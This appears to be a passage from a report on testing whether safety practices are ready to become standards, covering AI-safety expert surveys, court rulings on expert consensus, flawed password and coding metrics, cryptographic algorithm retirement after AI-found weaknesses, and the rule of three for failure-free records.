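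The survey results are also conditional, because Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Those are the things most likely to go wrong with an immature practice. At least 91% of respondents accepted every measure as technically feasible, but some of those who added comments pointed out that auditors had no standard methods of evaluation. Uuk and colleagues also warn that thinking a measure is effective is different from wanting to adopt it.

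The 2023 sample was full of company staff, but only six respondents (7.9%) in the second survey worked in industry, although industry made up 17.2% of those invited. Three of the second survey's six authors worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI. The two surveys also share an author, and the second took many of its measures from the first. It is still encouraging that audits and risk assessments did well with two such different samples.

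Both surveys are now dated. Schuett and colleagues sent out theirs weeks after GPT-4 was released, when almost no one had experience with the practices in question. A finding that experts expect audits to work is a forecast, and people who have since carried out audits may think differently.

Newer surveys are larger but mostly cover other subjects. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The experts held developers of general-purpose models and governments, regulators and standards bodies mainly responsible for dealing with AI risks, but the researchers did not ask them which safeguards work. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether public debate and company priorities reflected researchers' views. This is a far broader definition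 of the relevant profession, and it suits questions about attitudes better than questions about how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge.

*Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, chose its experts more systematically. The organisers divided the subject into 105 technical areas and invited the first authors of key publications in each, but only 10.6% replied. The invitees were clearly competent, though they also had a professional interest in the importance of their own field.

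Many experts want rules for frontier AI, but it is still unclear what those rules should say. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 93% of the 42 experts who answered its cybersecurity questions favoured mandatory regulation of AI's cybersecurity risks. Yet the survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was still asking which well-defined capability thresholds society should watch for. (The Future of Life Institute supported this survey too.) In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories agree that such tools do not yet exist. We also can't tell from a list of signatures how many colleagues read the statement and declined to sign.

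### When a whole trade is wrong

American courts have faced two objections to relying on agreement. One is that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt a precaution. In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning by radio. Other tugs on the route heard it and took shelter, but neither of these two had a working receiver. Their owner argued that tug operators did not generally supply radios, and in fact only one line did.

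The federal appeals court in New York held the owner liable in 1932. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care, but he refused to let a trade set its own standard, because a "whole calling may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Radio receivers were cheap and reliable enough, and Hand noted that there was no settled custom against them. Some owners had thought them necessary, and he concluded that those owners were right and the rest too slack. In German terms, a radio on a tug was state of the art but not yet an acknowledged rule, and Hand held the owner to the state of the art, the higher of the two standards.

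The other objection is that people can agree on something false. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man accused of murder wanted to use a blood-pressure test, a forerunner of the polygraph, to show that he was telling the truth. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia excluded the test because the principle behind a scientific technique had to be generally accepted in its field, and physiologists and psychologists did not yet accept this one. The rule spared judges from deciding scientific questions themselves, and in this case it kept out a doubtful method.

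But the result depends on how a court defines the field. Lie detection looks well accepted if the field is limited to polygraph examiners. American courts admitted bite-mark comparisons for decades, largely on the word of the forensic dentists who made them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later reviewed the evidence and concluded that the method lacked a sufficient scientific foundation. The dentists were competent in the ordinary sense and sincerely agreed, but their reputations and fees depended on the technique, and few outsiders had examined it.

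The Supreme Court dropped general acceptance as the sole test for federal courts in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two families blamed an anti-nausea drug for their sons' birth defects. Lower courts had excluded their experts' evidence, which included an unpublished reanalysis of earlier studies, because the methods were not generally accepted. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the *Frye* test. Judges should ask whether anyone can test a theory and has done so, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique gives wrong answers and whether standards control its use. General acceptance remained on the list as one consideration among several. (The families lost again when the case went back to the appeals court, and some states still follow *Frye*.)

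A rule-maker should take both objections seriously, but agreement still has some value. Hand was judging one accident with the evidence in front of him, whereas a standard gives instructions in advance to thousands of people. A crude rule that everybody can follow may therefore protect more people than a correct one that half the trade misreads. If practitioners already use a method and agree on it, they probably understand its terms in the same way, can buy the equipment and know roughly what it costs. Inspectors can also learn the method from them.

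Consensus is therefore better evidence that a rule is workable than that it is right, so the rule-maker needs other tests of whether it is right. When practitioners disagree, their recorded reasons matter. If tug owners object only that radios are a nuisance, the case resembles the T.J. Hooper and the rule-maker can go ahead. But if physiologists object that blood pressure rises for many reasons besides lying, nobody should codify the lie-detector test until somebody answers them.

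### Signs of false consensus

Vague wording is the easiest sign of superficial agreement to spot. The 2023 survey included statements that companies should set "appropriate safety restrictions" and take "adequate measures" against espionage. Disagreeing would more or less mean favouring inappropriate restrictions and inadequate measures. Replacing each such adjective with something an inspector could check, then asking the same people again, shows how much they had agreed on. When Schuett and colleagues named particular ways of restricting a model, such as releasing it in stages, the average agreement score fell from 1.8 to between 1.2 and 1.3. They thought this was because the right choice depends on circumstances, which is a good reason not to prescribe one.

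A narrow committee can agree easily by leaving out people who would object, as the drafters of the 1892 steamboat bill did. It helps to look at who declined an invitation or resigned, as well as who signed. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that their list probably favoured experts they already knew, and suggested that later surveys include safety engineers and people from aviation and nuclear power. Such people have seen audits and incident reporting succeed and fail elsewhere, and might have been more critical.

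Sometimes nobody objects to a practice because nobody has tried it yet. Firms discover that a rule is ambiguous, or that two of its clauses conflict, when they have to apply it. Unanimous support for an untried practice deserves less trust than 80% support for one that the dissenting 20% have used and can criticise in detail.

Asking practitioners for numbers is the most revealing way to test whether they agree. The experts in the Delphi study agreed fairly well on the typical severity of harm from AI but differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. They also agreed much more at the extremes of the scale than in the middle. When the median answer was that a group was "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, 81% of the ratings met the consensus threshold, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of that gap may come from the scale itself, since everyone with a strong opinion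 ends up at the same end. But rules often need thresholds in the middle, where a danger becomes serious enough to justify the expense. Developers have the same trouble setting thresholds in their safety frameworks, which sometimes lack quantitative ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

A committee can check for agreement in an afternoon. Each member writes down, without consulting the others, the figure they think the rule should contain, such as a pressure, an interval between inspections, or the share of dangerous models that a test may miss. If the figures are close, the committee has something to codify. If one member would let the test miss one dangerous model in ten and another would allow one in ten thousand, they agree only that there should be a test.

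## Testing whether the measures are valid

Suppose every member of a committee agrees that inspectors may miss no more than one cracked boiler in a hundred. Their agreement is of little use unless someone can find out how many inspectors actually miss. A codified practice needs a measure because an auditor must be able to tell whether a firm complies, and because compliance must make systems safer. Software engineers have had trouble with both, and several researchers have studied why.

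### What an auditor can check

Fenton and Page (1993), in *Towards the evaluation of software engineering standards*, treated a standard as a list of requirements and found that, for most of them, an assessor could not decide objectively whether a project complied.

In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) give examples from IEC 1508, an international standard for safety-related electronics that later became IEC 61508. One clause required source code to "be readable, understandable, and testable". Programmers could not tell what that required, and assessors could only offer an opinion on whether code complied. Another clause required a verification report at the end of each project phase. Assessors could easily check that a report existed, but developers had little idea what an acceptable one contained, so a worthless report could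 pass.

The British standard for pushchairs is a much better test of the finished product than DEF-STAN 00-55, a British defence standard for safety-critical software. All 28 of the pushchair standard's requirements concern the pushchair itself, and an assessor can check each one objectively. Of the 115 requirements in DEF-STAN 00-55, 88 concern the development process, 13 concern resources such as staff and tools, and 14 concern internal features of the product, so none concerns how the finished software performs in use.

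The comparison is a little unfair, because pushchairs resemble one another while most safety-critical programs are partly new, as Fenton and Neil acknowledge. Rules about process may be the only rules a young field can write. But someone still has to show that the process leads to safer products, and Fenton and Neil found no evidence that any existing software standard was effective.

### Repeatability, construct validity and predictive validity

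A measure is repeatable if competent people who measure the same thing get about the same result. One way to test this is to have two assessors examine the same items without conferring. But the percentage of items they agree on can mislead when nearly everything passes. If two inspectors each pass 90% of boilers at random, they will still agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If two inspectors who each pass 90% of boilers agree on 85% of them, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, which is poor.

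A measure has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. The inspector who passed the Grover boiler was judging only visible soundness, since the crack was hidden inside the lap joint. The best evidence of validity comes from items whose true condition the experimenter knows. An experimenter could cut cracks of known size into some test joints, leave others intact and see whether inspectors can tell them apart. The experimenter could also change something irrelevant, such as the paint, and check that the score stays the same.

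Predictive validity means that the score forecasts harm. To show it, researchers record the scores first and count the failures afterwards. The score has to beat a simple guess, such as assuming that every boiler is equally likely to fail, and it has to do so on equipment other than the boilers on which somebody first noticed the pattern. (How many failures this takes is a question for the test of the operating record.)

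A measure can be repeatable and still be useless. Two people who weigh a boiler will get the same figure, but they can't tell from it whether the boiler is cracked.

### How a password formula failed

*Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2006) updated advice on logging in to government systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published in 2004 as SP 800-63. An appendix estimated password strength in bits of entropy. A secret drawn at random from 2^H equally likely values has H bits. For passwords that people choose themselves, the appendix counted 4 bits for the first character, 2 for each of the next seven, 1.5 for each from the ninth to the twentieth, and 1 for each after that. A rule requiring capitals and non-alphabetic characters added 6 bits, and a check against a large dictionary added up to 6 more.

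Take "Password1!", under a policy that requires ten characters of mixed types but has no dictionary check:

4 + (7 × 2) + (2 × 1.5) + 6 = 27 bits

The less strict of two security levels allowed an attacker at most a 1 in 1,024 (2^10) chance of guessing a given user's password over the password's lifetime. According to the formula, a system could therefore allow 2^27 / 2^10 = 131,072 wrong guesses. A real attacker would need far fewer, since attackers try passwords like "Password1!" early. The dictionary check would probably have caught it, because Burr and colleagues wanted the check to reject simple variations on English words. Without the check, the bonus for mixed characters still multiplied the permitted guesses by 64.

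The formula rested on experiments in which the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text. His figures estimate the average information in a text, whereas an attacker starts with the most popular passwords. Suppose half of all users pick the same password and the other half have random ones of 60 bits each. The overall entropy is 31 bits, which would justify allowing about two million guesses per account, but the attacker gets into half the accounts with the first guess.

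In 2010 Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, checked the formula against more than 32 million passwords that a hacker had stolen from RockYou, a maker of social network applications, and posted online. They tried five million of the passwords, most popular first, on a separate million. For passwords of at least eight characters, the formula gives 18 bits, which permits 256 guesses. Those guesses cracked 6.04% of the passwords, about 62 times the 0.097% that the guideline tolerated.

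Requiring longer passwords did not help, because the formula also permitted more guesses as the length went up. Those guesses cracked 3.21% of passwords when the minimum was seven characters and 7.12% when it was ten. Adjusting the bits could not fix the formula either, because it overestimated the safety of weak passwords and underestimated that of strong ones. For seven-character passwords, it predicted that 50,000 guesses would crack about 76%, but they cracked only a little over 25%.

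The data had two limits, though neither comes close to explaining a 62-fold error. People may choose better passwords at work than for a social network. RockYou's users also had not been following a single policy, so Weir and colleagues simulated each policy by selecting the passwords that happened to satisfy it. People who choose a long password without being told to are probably more careful than average, so a real length rule might do even worse than the simulated one.

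Burr and colleagues had warned that the formula was a very rough rule of thumb and that they had little data on the passwords users choose. They even expected people to put the capital letter first and the punctuation last. Many organisations nevertheless based their password policies on the guideline. The method for testing it dated back to at least 1978, when Morris and Thompson tried a dictionary of 250,000 words on the passwords of about 3,000 users and cracked a third of them. But NIST lacked a large collection of real passwords, because system administrators were reluctant to share the ones they held.

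NIST reversed the advice in 2017. Secure Ideas (2018), a security consultancy, pointed out that the new text only recommended against scheduled password changes, but required rejecting common or compromised passwords and limiting the rate of login attempts. NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the 2025 revision, explains that breached databases showed less benefit from mixed-character rules than experts had first thought, while the rules made passwords much harder to use and remember. It relies mainly on length and a blocklist of common passwords instead. Schneier on Security's *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules* reproduces a draft that required at least eight characters and recommended 15.

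The evidence for blocklists is better. When Weir and colleagues banned the 50,000 most popular passwords, 4,096 guesses cracked 0.848% of the remaining passwords of seven or more characters. Without a blocklist, just 64 guesses had cracked 3.21%. Blocklists were therefore a sound practice, but the formula was still not a valid measure, because the share cracked with a blocklist was almost nine times what it predicted.

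### Coding rules that did not predict faults

MISRA C is a set of rules for writing safer C programs. A consortium of British car-industry companies first published it in 1998 and revised it in 2004, and other industries have adopted it widely. In *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, Boogerd and Moonen (2008) tested the revised rules on driver software for a small card that lets a phone receive television. The developers at the chip maker NXP had not followed any coding standard, so the violations were still in the code.

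Boogerd and Moonen ran an automatic checker on 214 versions of the software, from August 2006 to June 2007, and followed each violation from one version to the next. They counted a violation as a hit if a programmer fixed a reported fault by changing or deleting the offending line. Otherwise, including when the violation survived to the end, they counted it as a false alarm. Fixes had touched 17% of all lines in the project's history, so a checker that flagged lines at random would have been right 17% of the time.

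The programmers had broken 72 of the 141 rules, and only those could be tested. Nine of these predicted faults significantly better than chance, and 29 never correctly predicted one. Any change to a program may introduce a new fault, with a probability that an earlier study by Adams put at 15%. If that figure applied here, correcting the violations would have been worthwhile for only 11 of the 72 rules. Boogerd and Moonen concluded that following the whole standard might have made the software less reliable.

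Even nine is generous, because four of those rules had only two violations each, one of which was a hit. Two lines picked at random would include at least one hit 31% of the time (1 − 0.83²), so those four results could easily be luck. But the method also misses some successes, because a fix that only adds new code leaves no offending line to match. A television driver may also lack the rare, dangerous faults that a car maker worries about most.

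When Boogerd and Moonen used a cruder analysis, comparing the density of violations with the density of known faults over time, 40 rules appeared to be related to faults. Only seven of those were among the nine that passed the line-by-line test. The two densities can fall together near the end of a project merely because programmers are tidying up.

The results also did not carry over to other software. *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009) studied a larger and more mature television component from the same company. This time 88 rules could be tested, and ten consistently beat chance. The paper counts only one rule that had also done well in the first project, although its published figures suggest a second. It recommends starting a project with a small set of rules suited to its field and adding others that prove to be good predictors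 there. This advice is sensible for a company with a long-running product but awkward for a standards body that wants one list for everybody.

The doubts extend well beyond MISRA C. *Evaluating Software Engineering Standards* (Pfleeger, Fenton and Page, 1994) counted more than 250 software engineering standards and suggested that these standards codified approaches whose effectiveness nobody had rigorously demonstrated. The paper came out of a project to develop an objective way of assessing standards. The Centre for Software Reliability's *SMARTIE* describes the project as a collaboration with British Rail and four companies. *Science and Substance* (Fenton, Pfleeger and Glass) made the same complaint about 25 years of new software practices.

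These researchers advocated measurement, and a lack of evidence does not prove that the standards were useless. Some may have prevented many faults that nobody counted. Still, anyone who wants to make a practice compulsory should have to produce evidence that it works, since everyone else will bear the cost.

### How rewards spoil a measure

A measure that predicts safety can stop predicting it once a regulator or employer starts rewarding the score. This is usually called Goodhart's law. It happens because a score often reflects something else, such as how careful people are, and people who want the reward can raise the score without becoming more careful.

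Capital letters in passwords are a good example. Among the RockYou passwords, those with a capital were slightly longer on average (8.28 characters against 7.86) and more than twice as likely to contain a special character (7.87% against 3.15%). A capital was therefore a weak sign of a careful user. If a website requires one, careless users will add it in the easiest way, and it will no longer distinguish them from careful ones. NIST describes a user who wants "password", changes it to "Password1" when the site requires a capital and a number, and then to "Password1!" when it also requires a symbol.

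Coding rules are open to the same problem. Boogerd and Moonen could relate violations to faults because neither project had enforced a coding standard. Programmers who had to comply would probably have removed the violations right away. If managers reward a low count, programmers will rewrite every line that triggers a warning, including the harmless ones, and may introduce new faults. The count will then fall even if the software is no better. Researchers who validate a measure before a rule takes effect therefore need to check it again afterwards.

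Some measures are harder to game than others. If an inspector fills a boiler with water at well above its working pressure, the owner can hardly pass without a strong boiler. A signed form saying that somebody inspected the boiler is much easier to get. Rule-makers can also vary the details of a test without notice, and have it run by someone the firm does not pay. They can also track a second measure that carries no reward. If the rewarded score rises for years while the other stays flat, the rewarded score has probably stopped measuring safety.

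### Practices such as keeping records

One objection is that some good practices need no outcome measure. Keeping a register does not directly stop a boiler from bursting, and it would be very hard to show that firms with better records have fewer accidents. Yet without records nobody can investigate an accident or test any other practice. Boogerd and Moonen found that most project histories in their industrial settings lacked the information needed to link faults to changes in the code. Pfleeger and colleagues, whose case study covered almost two million lines of code, concluded that small changes to data collection standards could greatly improve what people know about a system.

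The objection is right that record-keeping should not need evidence that it reduces accidents, but an outsider can still test whether the records serve their purpose. They could take the records of twenty past faults and try to find the change that fixed each one. If they succeed with only three, the firm is keeping the wrong records, however complete its files look. Without such a test, an assessor can confirm little more than that the records exist, as with the verification reports in IEC 1508.

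This exception should cover only practices meant to provide information, not those meant to prevent harm directly. Requiring mixed characters in passwords also seemed obviously sensible, but it turned out to help less than expected.

### Running the test

1. Name the harm that the practice should reduce and the measure that will show whether a firm complies.
2. Have at least two assessors score the same sample separately, including borderline cases.
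3. Give the assessors items with known defects. Then ask somebody to get a high score as cheaply as possible without making anything safer.
4. Record scores before anyone knows the outcomes, and compare the score's predictions with a simple guess.
5. Repeat the comparison in a different setting, and again after the rule has taken effect.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Assessors cannot agree on who complies | Not ready to be a requirement. Rewrite it or offer it as advice |
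| Assessors agree, but the score misses known defects or is cheap to raise | Not ready. Look for another measure |
| The score picks out known defects, but there are no outcome data | Have firms measure and report the score, without a pass mark |
| There are enough outcome data, and the score does no better than a guess | Do not codify the measure, and withdraw any rule that depends on it |
| The score predicts harm in one setting | Codify it for that setting, with a date for checking it again |
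| The score predicts harm in several settings and still does so once firms are rewarded for it | Ready for a pass mark |
| The practice only provides information, and outsiders can use the records for their stated purpose | Ready as a record-keeping rule, with no claim that it reduces accidents |

The password formula would have failed at the third step in 2004, even without leaked data, because anyone asked to get a high score with little effort under a mixed-character rule could have typed "Password1!".

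## Testing whether the threat is stable

A measure that predicts harm today may stop predicting it if the danger changes. Before codifying a practice, a committee therefore has to ask whether the danger will stay roughly the same for longer than the document will be in force. The committee can start by breaking the practice's threat model into its parts.

### What a threat model contains

| Part | A boiler that may corrode | A medical record sent over the internet |
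|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | People near the boiler | The patient's privacy, possibly for decades |
| Source of the danger | Oxygen and acids in the water | Criminals or foreign intelligence services |
| Means | The plate gets thinner until it bursts | The attacker copies the traffic and breaks the encryption |
| Resources | Time, heat and badly treated water | Money, computers, mathematical knowledge and patience |
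| What the practice takes for granted | Pressure and water chemistry stay within the design limits, and an inspector looks in time | Nobody knows a quick way to solve the mathematical problem behind the encryption |

Committees easily overlook the last row, as the designers of early boiler safety devices did when they relied on careful operators.

Corrosion does not adapt to legislation. Oxygen corrodes steel the same way it did in 1905, which helps explain why a rule about riveted joints could still make sense in the 1971 ASME code. An inspector can also measure how much of the plate is left and estimate when it will be too thin.

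Human opponents can read the rule. If a building code prescribes one type of lock, burglars know which lock to practise on, and when one of them succeeds, the others can copy him within days. A rule against an opponent therefore tends to become less effective over time, and wide adoption can speed this up because a single discovery then works in more places.

The contrast is only partial, because people can change a natural hazard by changing what they build. When boiler makers switched from wrought iron to steel and raised the pressure, each change could bring a kind of failure that the old rules did not cover. But a committee can anticipate a new design and limit its rule to the materials and pressures that engineers have tested.

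### Comparing the threat's pace with the document's

The test begins with a list of the assumptions that the practice rests on, each worded so that it could be proved false. For example, RSA, a method of encrypting and signing messages, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. "RSA is secure" is too vague an assumption, but "Nobody will be able to factor a 2,048-bit number before 2035" is suitable because one successful attempt would refute it.

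The committee then finds out how long similar assumptions have lasted. MD5 and SHA-1, two methods of computing a short fingerprint of a file, came out in 1992 and 1995, and cryptographers had found serious weaknesses in both by 2005. The encryption standard AES, approved in 2001, is still sound. The committee has to include assumptions that have held, since looking only at famous failures would make assumptions in any field seem shorter-lived than they are.

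The committee also asks what happens to the practice if each assumption fails. The practice may weaken only a little, so that users can compensate, for instance with a longer key, or it may suddenly become worthless. With encryption, a failure can also expose past messages, because an opponent may store them today and read them once someone finds a way to break the encryption.

Finally, the committee compares these lifetimes with the time it takes to write and revise a standard. Roberts and Ziosi put drafting at 18 to 36 months, and ISO reviews each standard five years after publication. If the review finds a fault, the old text usually stays in force until a revision is ready. The table assumes that a revision takes as long as the first draft did.

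| Years since drafting began | Quick committee | Slow committee |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 1.5 | 3 |
| First review | 6.5 | 8 |
| Revised text | 8 | 11 |
| End of secrecy for a record encrypted just before the revision, if it must stay secret for ten years | 18 | 21 |

Assumptions made at the start must therefore hold for about 6.5 to 8 years to reach the first review. Suppose that these assumptions last ten years on average and are equally likely to fail in any year. The chance that one lasts t years is then e^(−t/10), or 52% for 6.5 years and 45% for 8. If the practice depends on three such assumptions and they fail independently, the chance that all three hold until the review is 9% to 14%. Even a single assumption would need an average life of about 76 years to have a 90% chance of lasting 8.

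The ten-year average is invented, and real failures don't arrive at a steady rate, but the arithmetic shows how wide the margin has to be. Assumptions about the chemistry of rust easily meet it, while few assumptions about what an attacker cannot do will come close. A committee with too small a margin can review the rule more often or write it so that a failed assumption does limited damage. A practice is not ready to codify if nobody can state the assumptions behind it.

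### How cryptographers retire an algorithm

Cryptographers expect their methods to fail eventually, and they write standards accordingly. A standard approves an algorithm only with keys of a certain length, and that approval eventually gets a withdrawal date. Key length determines the algorithm's strength, which cryptographers express in bits. Breaking an algorithm with n bits of strength should take about 2^n steps, so each extra bit of strength doubles the attacker's work. RSA has about 112 bits of strength with a 2,048-bit key and about 128 with a 3,072-bit key.

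NIST usually withdraws an algorithm in two stages. It first deprecates the algorithm, meaning that people may still use it but accept some risk, and later disallows it. The draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) sets out a timetable for the algorithms that a large quantum computer could break, mainly RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. It proposes deprecating them at 112 bits of security strength after 2030 and disallowing them at every strength after 2035.

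Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) published the final version on 27 October 2026. NIST kept 2035 as the end date but, as Ivezic (2026) explains in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, it now deprecates both families after 2030 at all approved key sizes. The draft, two years earlier, had exempted longer keys from deprecation. Federal agencies have milestones before 2035, which EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives as 2030 for agreeing on secret keys and 2031 for digital signatures.

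The retirement of SHA-1 shows how slowly such a timetable can work. People who sign a document digitally sign its fingerprint, so the signature is safe only if nobody can produce two different documents with the same fingerprint. NIST published SHA-1, which computes these fingerprints, in 1995, when finding such a pair should have taken about 2^80 steps. In February 2005 three cryptographers, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu, announced that 2^69 steps would be enough, about 2,000 times fewer. That was still a huge amount of computing, and nobody had yet produced a pair.

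NIST told federal agencies in 2006 to stop signing with SHA-1 after 2010, then let them continue at their own risk until the end of 2013. Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two documents with the same fingerprint in February 2017. NIST plans to phase out the last approved uses of SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after the announcement by Wang and her colleagues.

The original assumption lasted ten years, only a little longer than the slow committee needs to reach its first review. Most users avoided harm because 12 years passed between the first warning and the first real failure, and because NIST had already published stronger replacements, the SHA-2 family, in 2002. The change was still slow because developers had built SHA-1 into so much software and equipment.

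### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

The dates in NIST's new timetable began to look too generous after five weeks. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, a reason that had little to do with quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected the reactions, including confirmation from British officials that the discovery was real but no immediate threat. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

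Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, and nobody has confirmed outsiders' guesses. According to the statement, the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and do not immediately threaten the public. But both companies now plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and their critical systems will move sooner.

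SHA-1's users had 12 years between warning and failure, while these two companies have given themselves about seven months. Users of a flawed algorithm also have no wear to inspect, as they would with a corroding plate, because the algorithm works just as well after someone finds the flaw as it did before. A committee that waits for visible wear will therefore always act too late.

Replacing the old algorithms does not make the threat stable either. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that earlier the same week Anthropic had released separate research weakening the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards that everyone is supposed to adopt. Anthropic saw no practical break but was somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. The joint statement describes the two sets of findings as unrelated. Anthropic's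 *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that its researchers used an AI model in July to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that no production system relied on.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because so many new standards are still under consideration. He is right about HAWK, which is still a candidate and can be dropped with little disruption. His point is less reassuring for ML-KEM, because NIST standardised it in 2024 and companies have already started to install it.

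### Requiring systems that can change algorithms

A rule that only replaced RSA with ML-KEM would leave users just as exposed to the next discovery. A better rule would also require the ability to replace the algorithm, which specialists call crypto-agility. According to Otto, the NSA's advisory stresses that replaceability matters as much as strength, and it tells organisations to list the public-key algorithms they use and to deal with equipment they cannot update. Some of the people who recommend crypto-agility sell products for managing keys and certificates, but the case for it does not depend on them.

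An assessor could no more check "systems shall be agile" than "code shall be readable". A checkable clause might require the operator to list where each algorithm is used and, once a year, to switch a test copy of the system to a different approved algorithm within a set number of days. The approved algorithms would go in a separate list that the standards body can amend in weeks, while the duty to be able to switch would stay in the main text. That duty rests on the much safer assumption that some algorithm will one day fail.

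Supporting many algorithms for the sake of agility makes a system more complicated and may leave it accepting a weak one, so the rule must also require operators to turn old algorithms off. Some small devices cannot be updated, so the rule could limit their service life to the period for which cryptographers are willing to vouch for the algorithm.

Another protection is a hybrid key exchange, in which a conventional and a post-quantum algorithm each contribute to the secret key, so an attacker has to break both to get it. If each algorithm had a 45% chance of remaining unbroken for eight years and they failed independently, the chance that at least one survived would be about 70% (1 − 0.55²). Ivezic reports that NIST's final text confirms a route for such hybrids through the federal programme that validates cryptographic products.

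### When attackers only get faster

Attackers can also speed up without doing anything new, which undermines existing rules much less. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that attackers were working faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The NCSC judged that established good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

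If that is right, the threat model for ordinary security practice still has much the same source of danger and means of attack, and only the attackers' resources have grown. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed and scale of attacks but doubts that it will fundamentally change what attackers want. Rules requiring firms to install updates, remove forgotten accounts and protect their keys are therefore still worth codifying, and more urgent than before.

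The numbers in those rules are less stable. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, for example, gives firms 14 days to install fixes for serious flaws. Any such limit is a guess about how long attackers need, and the NCSC warned that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. A committee can shorten the deadline while keeping the duty to install fixes, if it has put the deadline somewhere easy to amend.

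The finding also covers only the attacks the NCSC knew about. The agency noted that current tools are noisy and easy to detect, but that later ones may not be. Quieter attacks would be underrepresented in its evidence, and they might be the ones that good practice does not stop. The agency's December follow-up, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), describes AI progress as changing the risk calculus for all organisations. A committee relying on the November finding should check it again within months rather than wait for a five-year review.

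## Testing the operating record

The Grover boiler ran for about fourteen years before it destroyed the factory in Brockton. As late as the evening of 19 March 1905, its owners could have pointed to a perfect operating record. A record from real use is persuasive because it includes the careless operators and odd conditions that laboratory tests leave out. But people tend to overestimate how much a clean record proves, which a committee can calculate with one line of arithmetic.

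### The rule of three

Suppose engineers open a relief valve 100 times and it works every time. They cannot conclude that it never sticks, but they can rule out high failure rates. If the valve sticks with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The engineers look for the p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

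(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Uses without a failure | 95% upper bound | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 in 33 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1 in 330,000 |

The bound is the worst failure rate that still fits the record reasonably well. The true rate may be far lower, but it can also be higher. A valve that sticks 3% of the time will pass 100 tests in a row about once in twenty attempts, so if twenty makers each submit a valve that bad, at least one will probably have a perfect record. A committee that wants 99% confidence would use 4.6/n instead of 3/n. If the valve fails once during the trials, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

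The rule also gives the number of failure-free trials needed to support a claimed failure rate, which is 3 divided by that rate. A claim of less than one failure in 10,000 uses requires 30,000 failure-free trials.

### Failures too rare to observe

Some required failure rates are too low to demonstrate from an operating record. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the best-known example, the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. Such a strict requirement is reasonable, because it still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a one in ten chance of such a failure over a 30-year working life, and each aircraft has many critical systems.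 But those figures imply only about 100 million flying hours per fleet, so gathering the evidence would take the whole working lives of thirty such fleets.

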